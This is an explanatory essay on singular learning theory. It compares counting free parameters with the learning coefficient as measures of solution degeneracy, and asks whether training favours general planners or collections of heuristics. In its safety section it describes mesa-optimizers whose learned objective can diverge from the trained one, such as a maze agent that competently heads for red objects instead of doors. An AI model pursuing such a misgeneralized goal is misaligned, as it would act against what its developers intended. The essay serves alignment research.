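# Counting free parameters versus the learning coefficient as measures of solution degeneracy

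## What are the two measures, and what are they used to decide?

In machine learning, a solution is degenerate when many nearby settings of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) do almost as well. Degeneracy may influence which solution training finds, so researchers have tried to measure it. One informal measure is the number of free parameters, meaning those the solution leaves unused. A more formal one is the learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Both measures bear on the AI safety question of whether training tends to produce a general planning algorithm or a large set of specialised rules.

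### Parameters, loss and the loss surface

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the one that actually came next. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly finds and makes the small change to the parameters that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a small random batch of examples at each step.

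We can picture the loss surface of a network with only two parameters as a landscape. One parameter runs east to west, the other runs north to south, and the height of the ground at each point is the loss there. Gradient descent is a walk downhill on this surface. A real network's loss surface has one horizontal axis per parameter, too many to picture, but people still speak of its valleys and basins.

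Modern networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, writes that "astronomically many" settings of a large network fit the examples perfectly and disagree wildly everywhere else. Levine also cites a result that even a two-layer network with only two parameters per example, plus one for each input dimension, can fit any labelling of its examples, including pure noise. So a perfect score on the training data is very weak evidence of what the network has learned.

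Some of this slack exists in every solution, so it can't help anyone choose between solutions. In a common type of network, for example, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the function the network computes. Other slack depends on the solution. If the weights leaving a unit are zero, the weights entering it can take any value, because nothing downstream uses the unit's output. A solution that relies on that unit doesn't have this slack.

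A degenerate solution is like a point at the bottom of a long, level trough, where a step across goes uphill but a step along the trough stays level. At the bottom of a round bowl, a step in any direction goes uphill. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss depends on only eight of them. The best settings then form a two-dimensional sheet, and moving along it doesn't change the loss.

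### Volume, and drawing networks at random

Degeneracy matters for training because of parameter volume, the amount of parameter space in which the network does about as well as it does at a given solution. A very crude training method shows why volume might matter. It draws every parameter at random and repeats until the network fits the data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) call this Guess & Check in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. If one draw in a million gives a network that fits the data perfectly in way A, and one in a billion gives a network that fits it perfectly in way B, Guess & Check will return A about a thousand times as often as B because A has the larger volume.

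Small differences in a basin's width become huge differences in its volume when there are many parameters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that making a basin twice as flat along every parameter doubles its volume once per parameter. The volume grows by a factor of about a thousand with ten parameters and about 10³⁰ with a hundred, which is still a tiny network.

Nobody trains real networks by drawing weights at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that this would produce a particular trained language model, or one that behaves almost identically. They used Pythia 31M, which is very small by current standards, and drew weights from the distribution that its training started from. The estimated chance was one in a number with 360 million zeros. One form of the volume hypothesis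 is that gradient descent, although it reaches a good solution vastly faster, still ends up in the various kinds of solution roughly in proportion to their volume.

The evidence for the volume hypothesis is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier tests that seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein ran Guess & Check on problems with at most 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated volumes with a method from molecular dynamics. They found that for many models, most of the low-loss volume generalises about as well as SGD's solutions, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy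 in image classifiers whose weights could only be plus or minus one, using training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

That is a neat reconciliation, but 600 images is still very few, and nobody deploys networks with two-valued weights. The shape of the network also seems to matter. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and proved that Guess & Check generalises better as the network gets deeper but worse as it gets wider. They doubt that the question of whether networks need gradient descent has a simple answer. These studies also test only how well networks generalise, and an image classifier can't settle whether volume favours planners over rules.

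Singular learning theory uses a more refined version of the same idea. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each parameter setting before the learner sees any data. As data comes in, settings that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight. The resulting distribution over parameters is the posterior. This process resembles Guess & Check, except that it weights each draw by how well it fits the data instead of discarding every draw that misses. A region of parameter space gets a large share of the posterior if its settings fit well, if it has a large volume, or both. If two regions fit equally well, the one with more volume gets the larger share.

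Scherlis and Belrose state the strongest volume hypothesis as the claim that training a network amounts to drawing a sample from the posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, and find it more realistic that training samples fairly between basins but not within each one. Murfet says in the same interview that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to SGD, and Levine calls it a central open question. So claims about what the posterior favours are best read, at least to begin with, as claims about an idealised learner.

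### A route planner and a list of turns

An example from *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, illustrates the two kinds of solution. A program must find its way through a maze. Suppose training only ever involves one maze. One solution is to memorise the turns that lead to the exit. Another is a route planner, which takes in a map of any maze and works out a path from start to finish. On the training maze, the two make exactly the same moves and have the same loss. In a new maze, the memorised turns no longer lead to the exit, but the planner still finds a path.

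The planner is a general optimizer, a learned algorithm that takes in a goal or problem from a wide class and works out a plan for it. This follows the definition of "general-purpose search" in johnswentworth's forum post *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). The list of turns is a very simple collection of heuristics, a solution made of many specialised rules that each cover some of the inputs. Such rules can be much better than rote memory. For example, simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, and a plant survives without planning by following rules tuned by evolution.

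The line between the two is blurry, because good planners also use heuristics. The strongest chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss search through possible moves, but they use learned heuristics to decide which moves to consider. A system is a general optimizer if it works out its plan from its goal, so that changing the goal changes the plan.

You also can't reliably tell the two apart by watching them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper behind that post and by the same group, defines an optimizer by its internal structure: it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition is a bit narrower than the one above because it requires an explicit objective, and broader because the objective can be fixed forever. The paper's counterexample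 is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very effectively but doesn't search for ways to do so, although its designer did.

A real route-finding network shows how hard this is in practice. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its origin, its destination and its turns so far. The best one made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its outputs looked little like Manhattan, and its performance dropped sharply when they forced the taxi into detours. They concluded that the network had no coherent map, so it seems to have been using a collection of heuristics.

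Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a very good map inside the same network. They could read the taxi's current position from the internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found a "goal compass", an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi kept making legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. They attribute the failures largely to the network confusing intersections whose internal representations overlap. Boosting the correct position signal raised success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

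One could fairly call this network a planner or two good heuristics working together. It takes in a destination and heads for it, as a planner would. But the parts that Beckmann and colleagues identify seem to choose one turn at a time, based on which moves are legal and which of those point toward the goal.

### Why the difference matters for safety

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red and it earns its reward for reaching a door. "Get to a door" and "get to something red" earn the same reward, so training can't separate them. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, a planner that learned the second goal will travel competently to the red objects. An agent that had memorised a list of turns would only bump into walls, which is a far less worrying failure.

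The group calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a "mesa-optimizer", and distinguishes the objective it acts on from the objective its programmers trained it with. The two can agree throughout training and differ afterwards. Because an optimizer can adjust its plans to a new situation immediately, without further training, it may remain skilled there even if its objective no longer agrees with the programmers'. People often leave out the group's caveat that it assumes internal search brings a coherent objective with it, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

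Levine describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to pick up a coin in a video game. The coin was at the far right of every training level, and when the researchers moved it, they found that the agent had learned to go right. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was planning a route to the right-hand end or following a rule about moving right. The difference hardly matters in that game, but it would matter a lot in a capable system with access to the outside world, so it would be useful to know in advance which kind of algorithm training favours.

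### The two measures

The first measure counts a solution's free parameters, which are weights that can each be changed alone without changing the loss. It ranks solutions with more free parameters as more degenerate. The second, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of low-loss parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls. A smaller coefficient means more degeneracy (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

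In his post, johnswentworth used the number of free parameters to argue that training should favour general-purpose search, because a compact algorithm leaves more parameters free. One commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, wasn't sure that the free directions in parameter space always line up with individual parameters, since a trough can run diagonally. The learning coefficient is more firmly linked to the idealised learner. According to *Patterning* (2026), it determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives with equal loss. Levine says that simplicity in this theory means a smaller learning coefficient, "not fewer parameters".

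In a comment on the same post, Murfet asked whether some general principle of Bayesian statistics makes general-purpose search algorithms tend to dominate the posterior. An argument based on unused parameters would provide such a principle only if the two measures rank a general optimizer and a collection of heuristics in the same order.

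## Why would leaving parameters unused favour a general optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues gave the original version of the argument in 2019, based on compression. Some tasks need very complex behaviour, but training methods tend to favour simple learned algorithms. An optimizer can meet both demands because a short procedure for working out what to do can replace a long list of actions. In their maze example, the list of turns gets longer as the maze grows, while a route-finding algorithm stays the same length. If training selected the shortest program, a single maze might be enough to produce a planner that can solve any maze.

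Leaving parameters unused should favour a general optimizer most when situations differ in detail but share a high-level structure. Chess, for example, has an enormous number of positions, but a single search strategy works for all of them. A network memorising random labels has no such structure to exploit, so compression is unlikely to help.

The group gave three possible reasons why training would favour simple algorithms. Programmers can add an explicit penalty on complexity. The architecture can have a built-in bias towards simplicity, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. And a network of limited size has to get as much performance as it can from its capacity.

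The group also made an argument that doesn't depend on size. Training has to tune heuristics for every situation the network will meet, whereas an optimizer can work only on the current one. The more varied the situations, the more this favours the optimizer. So someone who rejects the arguments below about parameters could still expect training to produce optimizers in varied environments.

### From fewer parameters to more volume

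johnswentworth's 2022 post on general-purpose search cites the compression argument and adds a mechanism, which is parameter volume. We can call the result the counting argument. Its steps are:

1. When a task is varied enough, a general optimizer needs fewer parameters than a collection of heuristics that performs equally well.
2. The parameters that a solution doesn't need are free to take any value.
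3. A solution with more free parameters fills more of the parameter space.
4. Training is more likely to find a solution that fills more of the parameter space.
5. So training is more likely to find the general optimizer.

He added the condition that the architecture must be able to express general search. He also called this the main argument for why networks with far more parameters than they need can generalise at all.

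A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a network has 40 parameters, each drawn uniformly from an interval of width 2. Suppose also that a general optimizer works whenever 24 of the parameters are within 0.1 of certain values, leaving the other 16 unused, while a collection of heuristics needs all 40 within 0.1 of certain values. Each window is 0.2 wide, a tenth of the interval, so each needed parameter lands in its window one time in ten. The optimizer therefore takes up 10⁻²⁴ of the parameter space and the heuristics take up 10⁻⁴⁰, so Guess & Check would return the optimizer 10¹⁶ times as often.

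Those 16 unused parameters give the planner an overwhelming advantage, but an easier task would reverse it. Suppose a list of turns uses one parameter per turn, and a planner needs 24 parameters however long the maze is. A maze with 40 turns gives the numbers above. In a maze with ten turns, the list has a share of 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10¹⁴ times the planner's. The counting argument favours the optimizer only if solving the task without one would take more parameters than the optimizer needs, and johnswentworth's post doesn't estimate how many an optimizer needs in any real network.

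### What the example assumes

The calculation is simple because it rests on several assumptions, and a real network could break any of them.

- Unused weights have no effect at any value. A real weight may be harmless near zero and harmful further out. If each of the 16 were harmless over only half its interval, the optimizer's share would fall by a factor of about 65,000.
- All the needed weights need the same precision. If the optimizer needed its 24 weights within ±0.02 instead of ±0.1, its advantage would be gone.
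- The needed weights are independent, so we can multiply their chances. This fails if only a combination of weights matters, such as the sum of two.
- The loss rises quadratically as a needed weight moves away from its best value. This determines what happens when we get stricter. Cutting the allowed loss by a factor of 100 then makes each window ten times narrower, and the shares become 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻⁸⁰. If the loss rose with the fourth power, each window would become only about three times narrower.
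- Both solutions have equal loss. If the heuristics fit the data better, a Bayesian learner could prefer them despite their smaller volume.
- There is one region of each kind. If 10¹⁶ different collections of heuristics did the job, each in its own region, together they would fill as much space as the single optimizer.
- Training samples by volume. The evidence for this is mixed even for how well networks generalise.

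### Vendrov's objections

Ivan Vendrov, who commented on johnswentworth's post, had already argued in his own post that gradient descent doesn't select for search. His main reason was that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. Human programmers often accept this because their own time costs more than the computer's. A neural network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory for producing each output. Any search has to fit within those limits, and the network could have used the same computation for better heuristics.

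Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2019. They expected a penalty on running time to disfavour optimizers, because it pushes training to do the work in advance and store the results as heuristics. They also speculated that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be an optimizer.

I think this objection weakens the counting argument more than Vendrov claimed, because it applies to the number of parameters as well as the running time.

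A program can reuse the same code each time it repeats a step, but an ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so it needs a new set of parameters for each repetition unless its layers share weights. If the planner's 24 parameters are a 12-parameter step laid out twice, a four-step problem needs 48 parameters, which is more than the heuristics use.

The budget is looser for a system that can store intermediate results and come back to them. Hubinger and colleagues expected such a memory to favour optimizers. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back has this kind of memory.

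Vendrov partly changed his mind after the post pointed out that there are general methods for producing heuristics. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide to which paths to try first. Vendrov wrote that this moved him substantially towards expecting algorithms like A*, a standard route-finding method, despite the computation they require. He still thought the argument from compactness was wrong for the machine learning of the time.

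His other objection was about distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. If large networks settle on solutions that leave many parameters free, he argued, we should be able to distill a model like GPT-3 into one with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. He wrote that people had managed to reduce the number of parameters by a factor of about two before performance dropped dramatically, and concluded that most of the parameters must be essential.

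Lucius Bushnaq replied that there was no reason to expect a factor of ten, since a basin with half its directions completely flat would already be very large. He also doubted that free directions line up with individual parameters. If they don't, a solution can have many free directions without having any parameters that one could delete.

Bushnaq is right about the factor of ten. In the 40-parameter example, deleting the unused parameters would make the network only 1.7 times smaller, less than the factor of two that Vendrov thought disappointing, yet the optimizer has 10¹⁶ times the volume. Vendrov also gave no source for the factor of two, which referred to the models and methods of 2022.

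Distillation is a poor test of the counting argument. Successful distillation shows that a smaller network can do the same task, but the large network may still be using all its parameters. If distillation fails, there may still be a suitable small network that training didn't find.

But Bushnaq's second point also creates a problem for the counting argument. If the free directions mix many weights, then a solution can have a large volume even though it uses every parameter. Volume would still be linked to free directions, but no longer to the number of parameters a solution needs, which is where the counting argument started.

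The two also disagreed about why large networks generalise. Vendrov credited weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, rather than any preference for short descriptions. Bushnaq thought the two explanations might be nearly equivalent. He summarised unpublished mathematics about the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how steeply a basin curves in each direction. He wrote that in networks with more parameters than they need, the curvature depends roughly on how many independent features the network computes and how large they are. Fewer and smaller features give a broader basin, so on this account we should count features instead of weights.

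### The narrow-teacher theorem

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) made part of the counting argument rigorous in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They studied Guess & Check in a setting where a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels and a wider "student" network has to learn them. They proved that a student drawn at random from those that fit the training data typically does well on new data, and that the number of examples it needs depends mostly on the size of the teacher.

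The proof counts the ways a student network can copy its teacher. Some of the student's hidden units take on the teacher's weights. The spare units have no effect on the output if their outgoing weights are zero, and their incoming weights can then take any value.

For example, a network with three inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 40 weights. Suppose each weight can take one of ten values, including zero. A teacher with six hidden units has 24 weights, the same number as the optimizer in the example. But copying it fixes 28 of the student's weights, because the four spare units also need outgoing weights of zero. The share of weight settings that copy the teacher this way is therefore 10⁻²⁸ instead of 10⁻²⁴, and the advantage over a solution that fixes all 40 weights falls from 10¹⁶ to 10¹². The advantage is still enormous, but each unused unit reduces it tenfold by fixing one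 weight.

To get from volume to generalisation, let p be the chance that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Guess & Check needs about 1/p draws to find such a student, so it is in effect choosing from about 1/p candidates. Ruling out the bad ones takes a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. To be exact, an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ needs no more than

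(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples. Suppose a student has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, its teacher has only five hidden units, and each weight again has ten possible values. The student has 101,000 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 1,500 of them. About 35,000 examples are then enough for a 95% chance of an error rate below 10%. The standard bound, which counts every weight, asks for about 2.3 million.

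The theorem makes strong assumptions. The labels must be binary and free of noise, the teacher must be as deep as the student, each weight must come from a finite set of values that includes zero, and the hidden units must output zero when their input is zero. Most importantly, a narrow teacher must exist. Buzaglo and colleagues estimated how narrow it would have to be for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset. For the bound to match the network's real error rate of about 30%, a teacher an eighth as wide, with about 241,000 parameters, would have to label the images correctly. They couldn't check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it.

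Random sampling does not favour sparse solutions in every kind of model. The same group tested a simple linear model in which the correct answer used a single input. Versions with two or three layers were hardly better at finding it than a version with one, and only much deeper versions showed a clear benefit.

### Continuous weights and free dimensions

Real networks have weights that vary almost continuously, and an exact copy of the teacher then has zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this for deep networks by letting each copied weight vary within a small window. The volume of the resulting set is a product of widths, as in the 40-parameter example:

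(2M)ᵃ × rᵇ × sᶜ

Here *a* is the number of weights that can take any value in an interval of width 2*M*, *b* is the number of copied weights, each confined to a window of width *r*, and *c* is the number of weights that keep the spare units switched off, each confined to a window of width *s*. With *a* = 16, *b* = 24, *c* = 0, *M* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the optimizer's volume divided by the volume of the whole space is 10⁻²⁴.

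The widths of the windows depend on how well the small network tolerates errors in its weights. In a generic network, small errors can grow exponentially with depth, so the windows have to shrink. The assumption of equal precision therefore looks doubtful for planners, because a planner that works through many steps in sequence could need much more precise weights than a shallow set of rules, although some deep networks are quite stable.

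Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong, though their guarantee weakens as the number of wrong labels grows. They call random sampling an unrealistic learning rule, and study it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training method.

In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) proved a result that counts dimensions instead of weights. The codimension is the total number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of parameter settings that compute the true function. Once the number of training examples reaches the codimension plus one, a random network that fits them perfectly has exactly zero error on new data. If a 16-dimensional set of settings computes the true function in our example, 25 examples are enough. A free direction that mixes many weights lowers the codimension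 as much as an unused weight does. The theorem needs noiseless labels, a true function that the network can represent exactly, and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover the common ReLU units, which have a sharp corner at zero.

All three theorems are about small or highly redundant solutions in general, and none compares an optimizer with a collection of heuristics. The narrow teacher could be either. Buzaglo and colleagues also treat two networks as equivalent if they give the same answers on the kind of data used in training, so their theorem doesn't distinguish a planner from a list of turns that agrees with it on every training maze. The theorems therefore give good support to the claim that solutions needing fewer parameters have more volume, but none to the claim that an optimizer needs fewer parameters.

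They also leave open whether training would find the larger region. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks with about as many training examples as parameters. With enough data, an ideal Bayesian learner switches abruptly to a solution that aligns with the teacher and predicts very well, but that solution may be hard for practical algorithms to reach.

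Hubinger and colleagues raised the same worry about optimizers in particular. Gradient descent needs a path along which performance keeps getting better. A planner may be useless until a large part of it is in place, whereas a collection of heuristics can improve one rule at a time.

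## What does the learning coefficient measure?

The 40-parameter example compared two volumes at a single tolerance, where every needed weight had to be within 0.1 of its best value. The choice of 0.1 was arbitrary. The learning coefficient avoids this choice by measuring how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

### Volume as the allowed loss falls

Take a solution and a small ball of parameter settings around it, small enough that nothing inside has a lower loss. The excess loss K(w) is the loss at a setting w minus the loss at the solution. V(ε) is the volume of the settings in the ball whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows a law:

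V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters, c is a constant, and the logarithms are natural. Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* how the law follows from a theorem in algebraic geometry. The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series.

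In most of the examples below, m is 1, so the logarithm drops out and the volume is a plain power of ε, which shrinks more slowly when λ is smaller.

In the law, c depends on the widths of the windows, while λ depends on the number of windows and the shape of the loss. The 40-parameter example did not separate these effects. Some changes that seemed so damaging there, such as making each unused weight harmless over only half its interval, change c but not λ.

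We can also read λ as a number of bits. Picking out a region that fills one part in 2ᵇ of the space takes b bits of information. When the allowed error ε is already small, halving it divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to pick out the settings that are still good enough. A solution with λ = 12 needs about 12 more bits per halving, and one with λ = 20 needs about 20. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) similarly describes λ as the amount of information needed to nudge a model towards a solution and away from other parameters.

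### Four small examples

In each of these the solution is at zero, and we only have to work out a length or an area.

- **K = w².** The excess loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- **K = w⁴.** Now w can go out to ε^(1/4) on either side. The length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 10⁻⁸ the interval is 0.02 long, a hundred times longer than the one for w².
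- **K = w₁² + w₂².** The good settings fill a disc of radius √ε, which has area πε, so λ = 1.
- **K = w₁²w₂⁴.** This loss is zero along both axes, so the good settings form two crossing strips instead of a disc. Here λ = 1/4, for the reasons below.

The last loss comes from a model that Lau and colleagues used as a test case. It predicts y as w₁w₂² times x, plus noise, and the true slope is zero. We measure the area where K < ε within the square where both weights run from −1 to 1. For a given w₁, the condition K < ε means that w₂ is closer to zero than ε^(1/4)/√|w₁|. Integrating these widths over w₁, with w₂ kept inside the square, gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Most of the area lies near w₂ = 0 because the loss rises very slowly there.

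The first two examples have the same single perfect solution, w = 0, but different learning coefficients. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives another pair of losses like this. The learning coefficient therefore depends on how quickly the loss rises around the perfect solutions, as well as on which solutions are perfect.

The disc example generalises to any number of parameters. If the loss is a sum of d squares, one for each parameter, the good settings fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2, and each ordinary parameter contributes 1/2. This is why *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the theory, treats the learning coefficient as a measure of effective dimension. The single weight in w⁴ contributes only 1/4, so it counts as half a parameter.

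### Changing coordinates

Most losses are too complicated to integrate like this. The general method is to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers, and then read λ off the exponents. It goes as follows:

1. Find new coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K is u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d), up to a factor that stays safely above zero.
2. Work out how much the change of coordinates stretches or squeezes volume at each point. Near the solution this factor behaves like |u₁|^h₁ × … × |u_d|^h_d.
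3. Compute (h + 1)/2k for each coordinate, ignoring any with k = 0, since the loss doesn't depend on those.
4. The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is how many coordinates tie for it.

k is half the power of a coordinate in the loss, and h is its power in the volume factor. One set of coordinates often can't cover the whole neighbourhood. In that case we use several overlapping patches and take the smallest λ found in any of them. m is then the largest number of coordinates tied at that λ in any one patch.

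The formula is easy to check with one coordinate. If u^(2k) is below ε, then |u| is below ε^(1/2k). Adding up the volume factor |u|^h over that interval gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/2k). With several coordinates, each contributes its own strip, and we take the minimum exponent because the widest strip dominates as ε shrinks.

For the disc, we can set w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂, which turns the loss w₁² + w₂² into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor 1 + u₂² can be ignored because it never falls below 1. The volume factor is |u₁|. So k = 1 and h = 1, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the area of the disc. These coordinates cover the settings where w₂ is no larger in magnitude than w₁, and swapping the two weights covers the rest with the same result.

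In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) computes λ for a harder case, a small neural network with three parameters and loss K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of his four coordinate patches, a = r, b = s and c = rs(st − 1), so the loss becomes r²s⁴(1 + t²), with a volume factor of |r|s². The coordinate r gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and s gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas three ordinary parameters would give λ = 3/2.

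A theorem Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic loss, and Watanabe notes that λ and m are the same whichever ones we pick. But Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe finding these coordinates as notoriously difficult and generally impractical. They present what they believe is the first algorithm that gives the exact λ for any polynomial loss with two parameters. For a network with millions of parameters, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

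If a loss is the sum of two parts that share no parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs, so w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the loss is the product of two such parts, its coefficient is the smaller of theirs, so w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4. The result for sums would apply to a collection of heuristics if each heuristic had its own parameters and added its own term to the loss. The collection's λ would then be the sum of the λ values of its heuristics.

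### Where the logarithm comes from

The loss K = w₁²w₂² is already a product of powers. Both weights have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give 1/2. The minimum is therefore λ = 1/2, and both coordinates attain it, so m = 2.

We can also check this by computing the area. Levine uses the same example and finds an area of order √ε log(1/ε). In the square where w₁ and w₂ each run from −1 to 1, the exact area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). If K were w₁², leaving w₂ free, the good settings would form a single strip of area 4√ε. The crossing strips have 5.6 times the area of the single strip at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10.2 times at ε = 10⁻⁸.

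Two strips of constant width would have at most twice the area of one. The remaining area comes from the strips widening towards the crossing. When w₁ is 0.1, w₂ can be ten times further from zero than when w₁ is 1, and when w₁ is 0.01 it can be a hundred times further. Each tenfold range of w₁ contributes the same area, and the logarithm appears because the number of these ranges grows logarithmically as ε falls.

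The logarithmic factor grows without limit as ε shrinks, but more slowly than any power of 1/ε. So multiplicity matters mostly when comparing solutions with the same λ.

### From volume to the posterior

Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen n examples, and the loss is the negative log probability a setting gives each example, averaged over the examples. A setting with excess loss K then gets about e^(−nK) times the weight of the best setting. Settings with K well below 1/n get nearly as much weight as the best one, and settings with K far above 1/n get almost none. The total weight of the region around a solution is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is the average training loss at the solution.

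The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of this total weight. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives Watanabe's formula:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The region with the lower free energy gets more of the posterior, and each unit of difference multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7. *Patterning* calls the resulting preference for low-λ solutions at equal loss "internal model selection".

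The terms the formula omits stay bounded as n grows. These include the constant c and the effect of the prior, provided the prior isn't zero at the solution. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, fails this condition because it is zero at singular points. Watanabe notes that it raises λ to at least d/2 in a singular model. A learner with that prior would no longer favor degenerate solutions.

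The proof also needs independent examples, an analytic loss and a condition on how much the loss varies between examples. The last condition holds if some choice of parameters makes the network match the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives the formula's leading terms for agents that learn from reward, such as an agent in a maze, with regret in place of loss. The paper also warns that the prior can play a significant role when n is small.

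### The regular case

A model is regular at a solution if that solution is the only best one and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around it. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the exact conditions, which also require the solution to lie inside the parameter space and not on its edge. Then λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes

free energy ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

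This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still use to choose between models. It adds a penalty of half of log n for each parameter, so a model with more parameters is preferred only if it fits the data well enough to offset its larger penalty. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a forum post introducing the theory, describes the BIC as a formal version of Occam's razor.

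After n examples, the posterior in a quadratic bowl has a width of about 1/√n in each of the d directions, so its volume is about n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of the volume is (d/2) log n, and the factor of 1/2 comes from the bowl's quadratic shape.

The steepness of the bowl hardly matters when n is large, because curvature contributes only half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, which doesn't grow with n. A measure of sharpness that uses only the Hessian therefore describes a correction to the BIC. This correction can be large in a network with many parameters, but with enough data it becomes negligible compared with the terms that grow with n.

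The learning coefficient also determines how well the Bayesian learner predicts. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), the leading term of its error on new data is λ/n. With a million examples, λ = 12 gives an expected error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ nats per example and λ = 20 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a loss one nat lower means the model assigned e times as much probability to the right answer.

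### How much loss a lower λ can make up for

The loss in the 40-parameter example is quadratic, so each needed weight adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ. The optimizer needs 24 weights, which gives λ = 12, while the collection of heuristics needs all 40, which gives λ = 20.

With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so the gap of 8 in λ corresponds to 8 × 13.8, or about 110 nats of free energy. If the optimizer and the heuristics fit the data equally well, the optimizer gets about 10⁴⁸ times the posterior weight. The window picture gives the same number. A million examples narrow each window by a factor of about a thousand, and the heuristics have 16 more windows, so the total factor is about 1000¹⁶, or 10⁴⁸.

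This 110-nat advantage is a total for the whole dataset, so with a million examples it comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats per example. If the heuristics' training loss is lower by that much per example, the two regions are equally favored, and any larger difference favors the heuristics.

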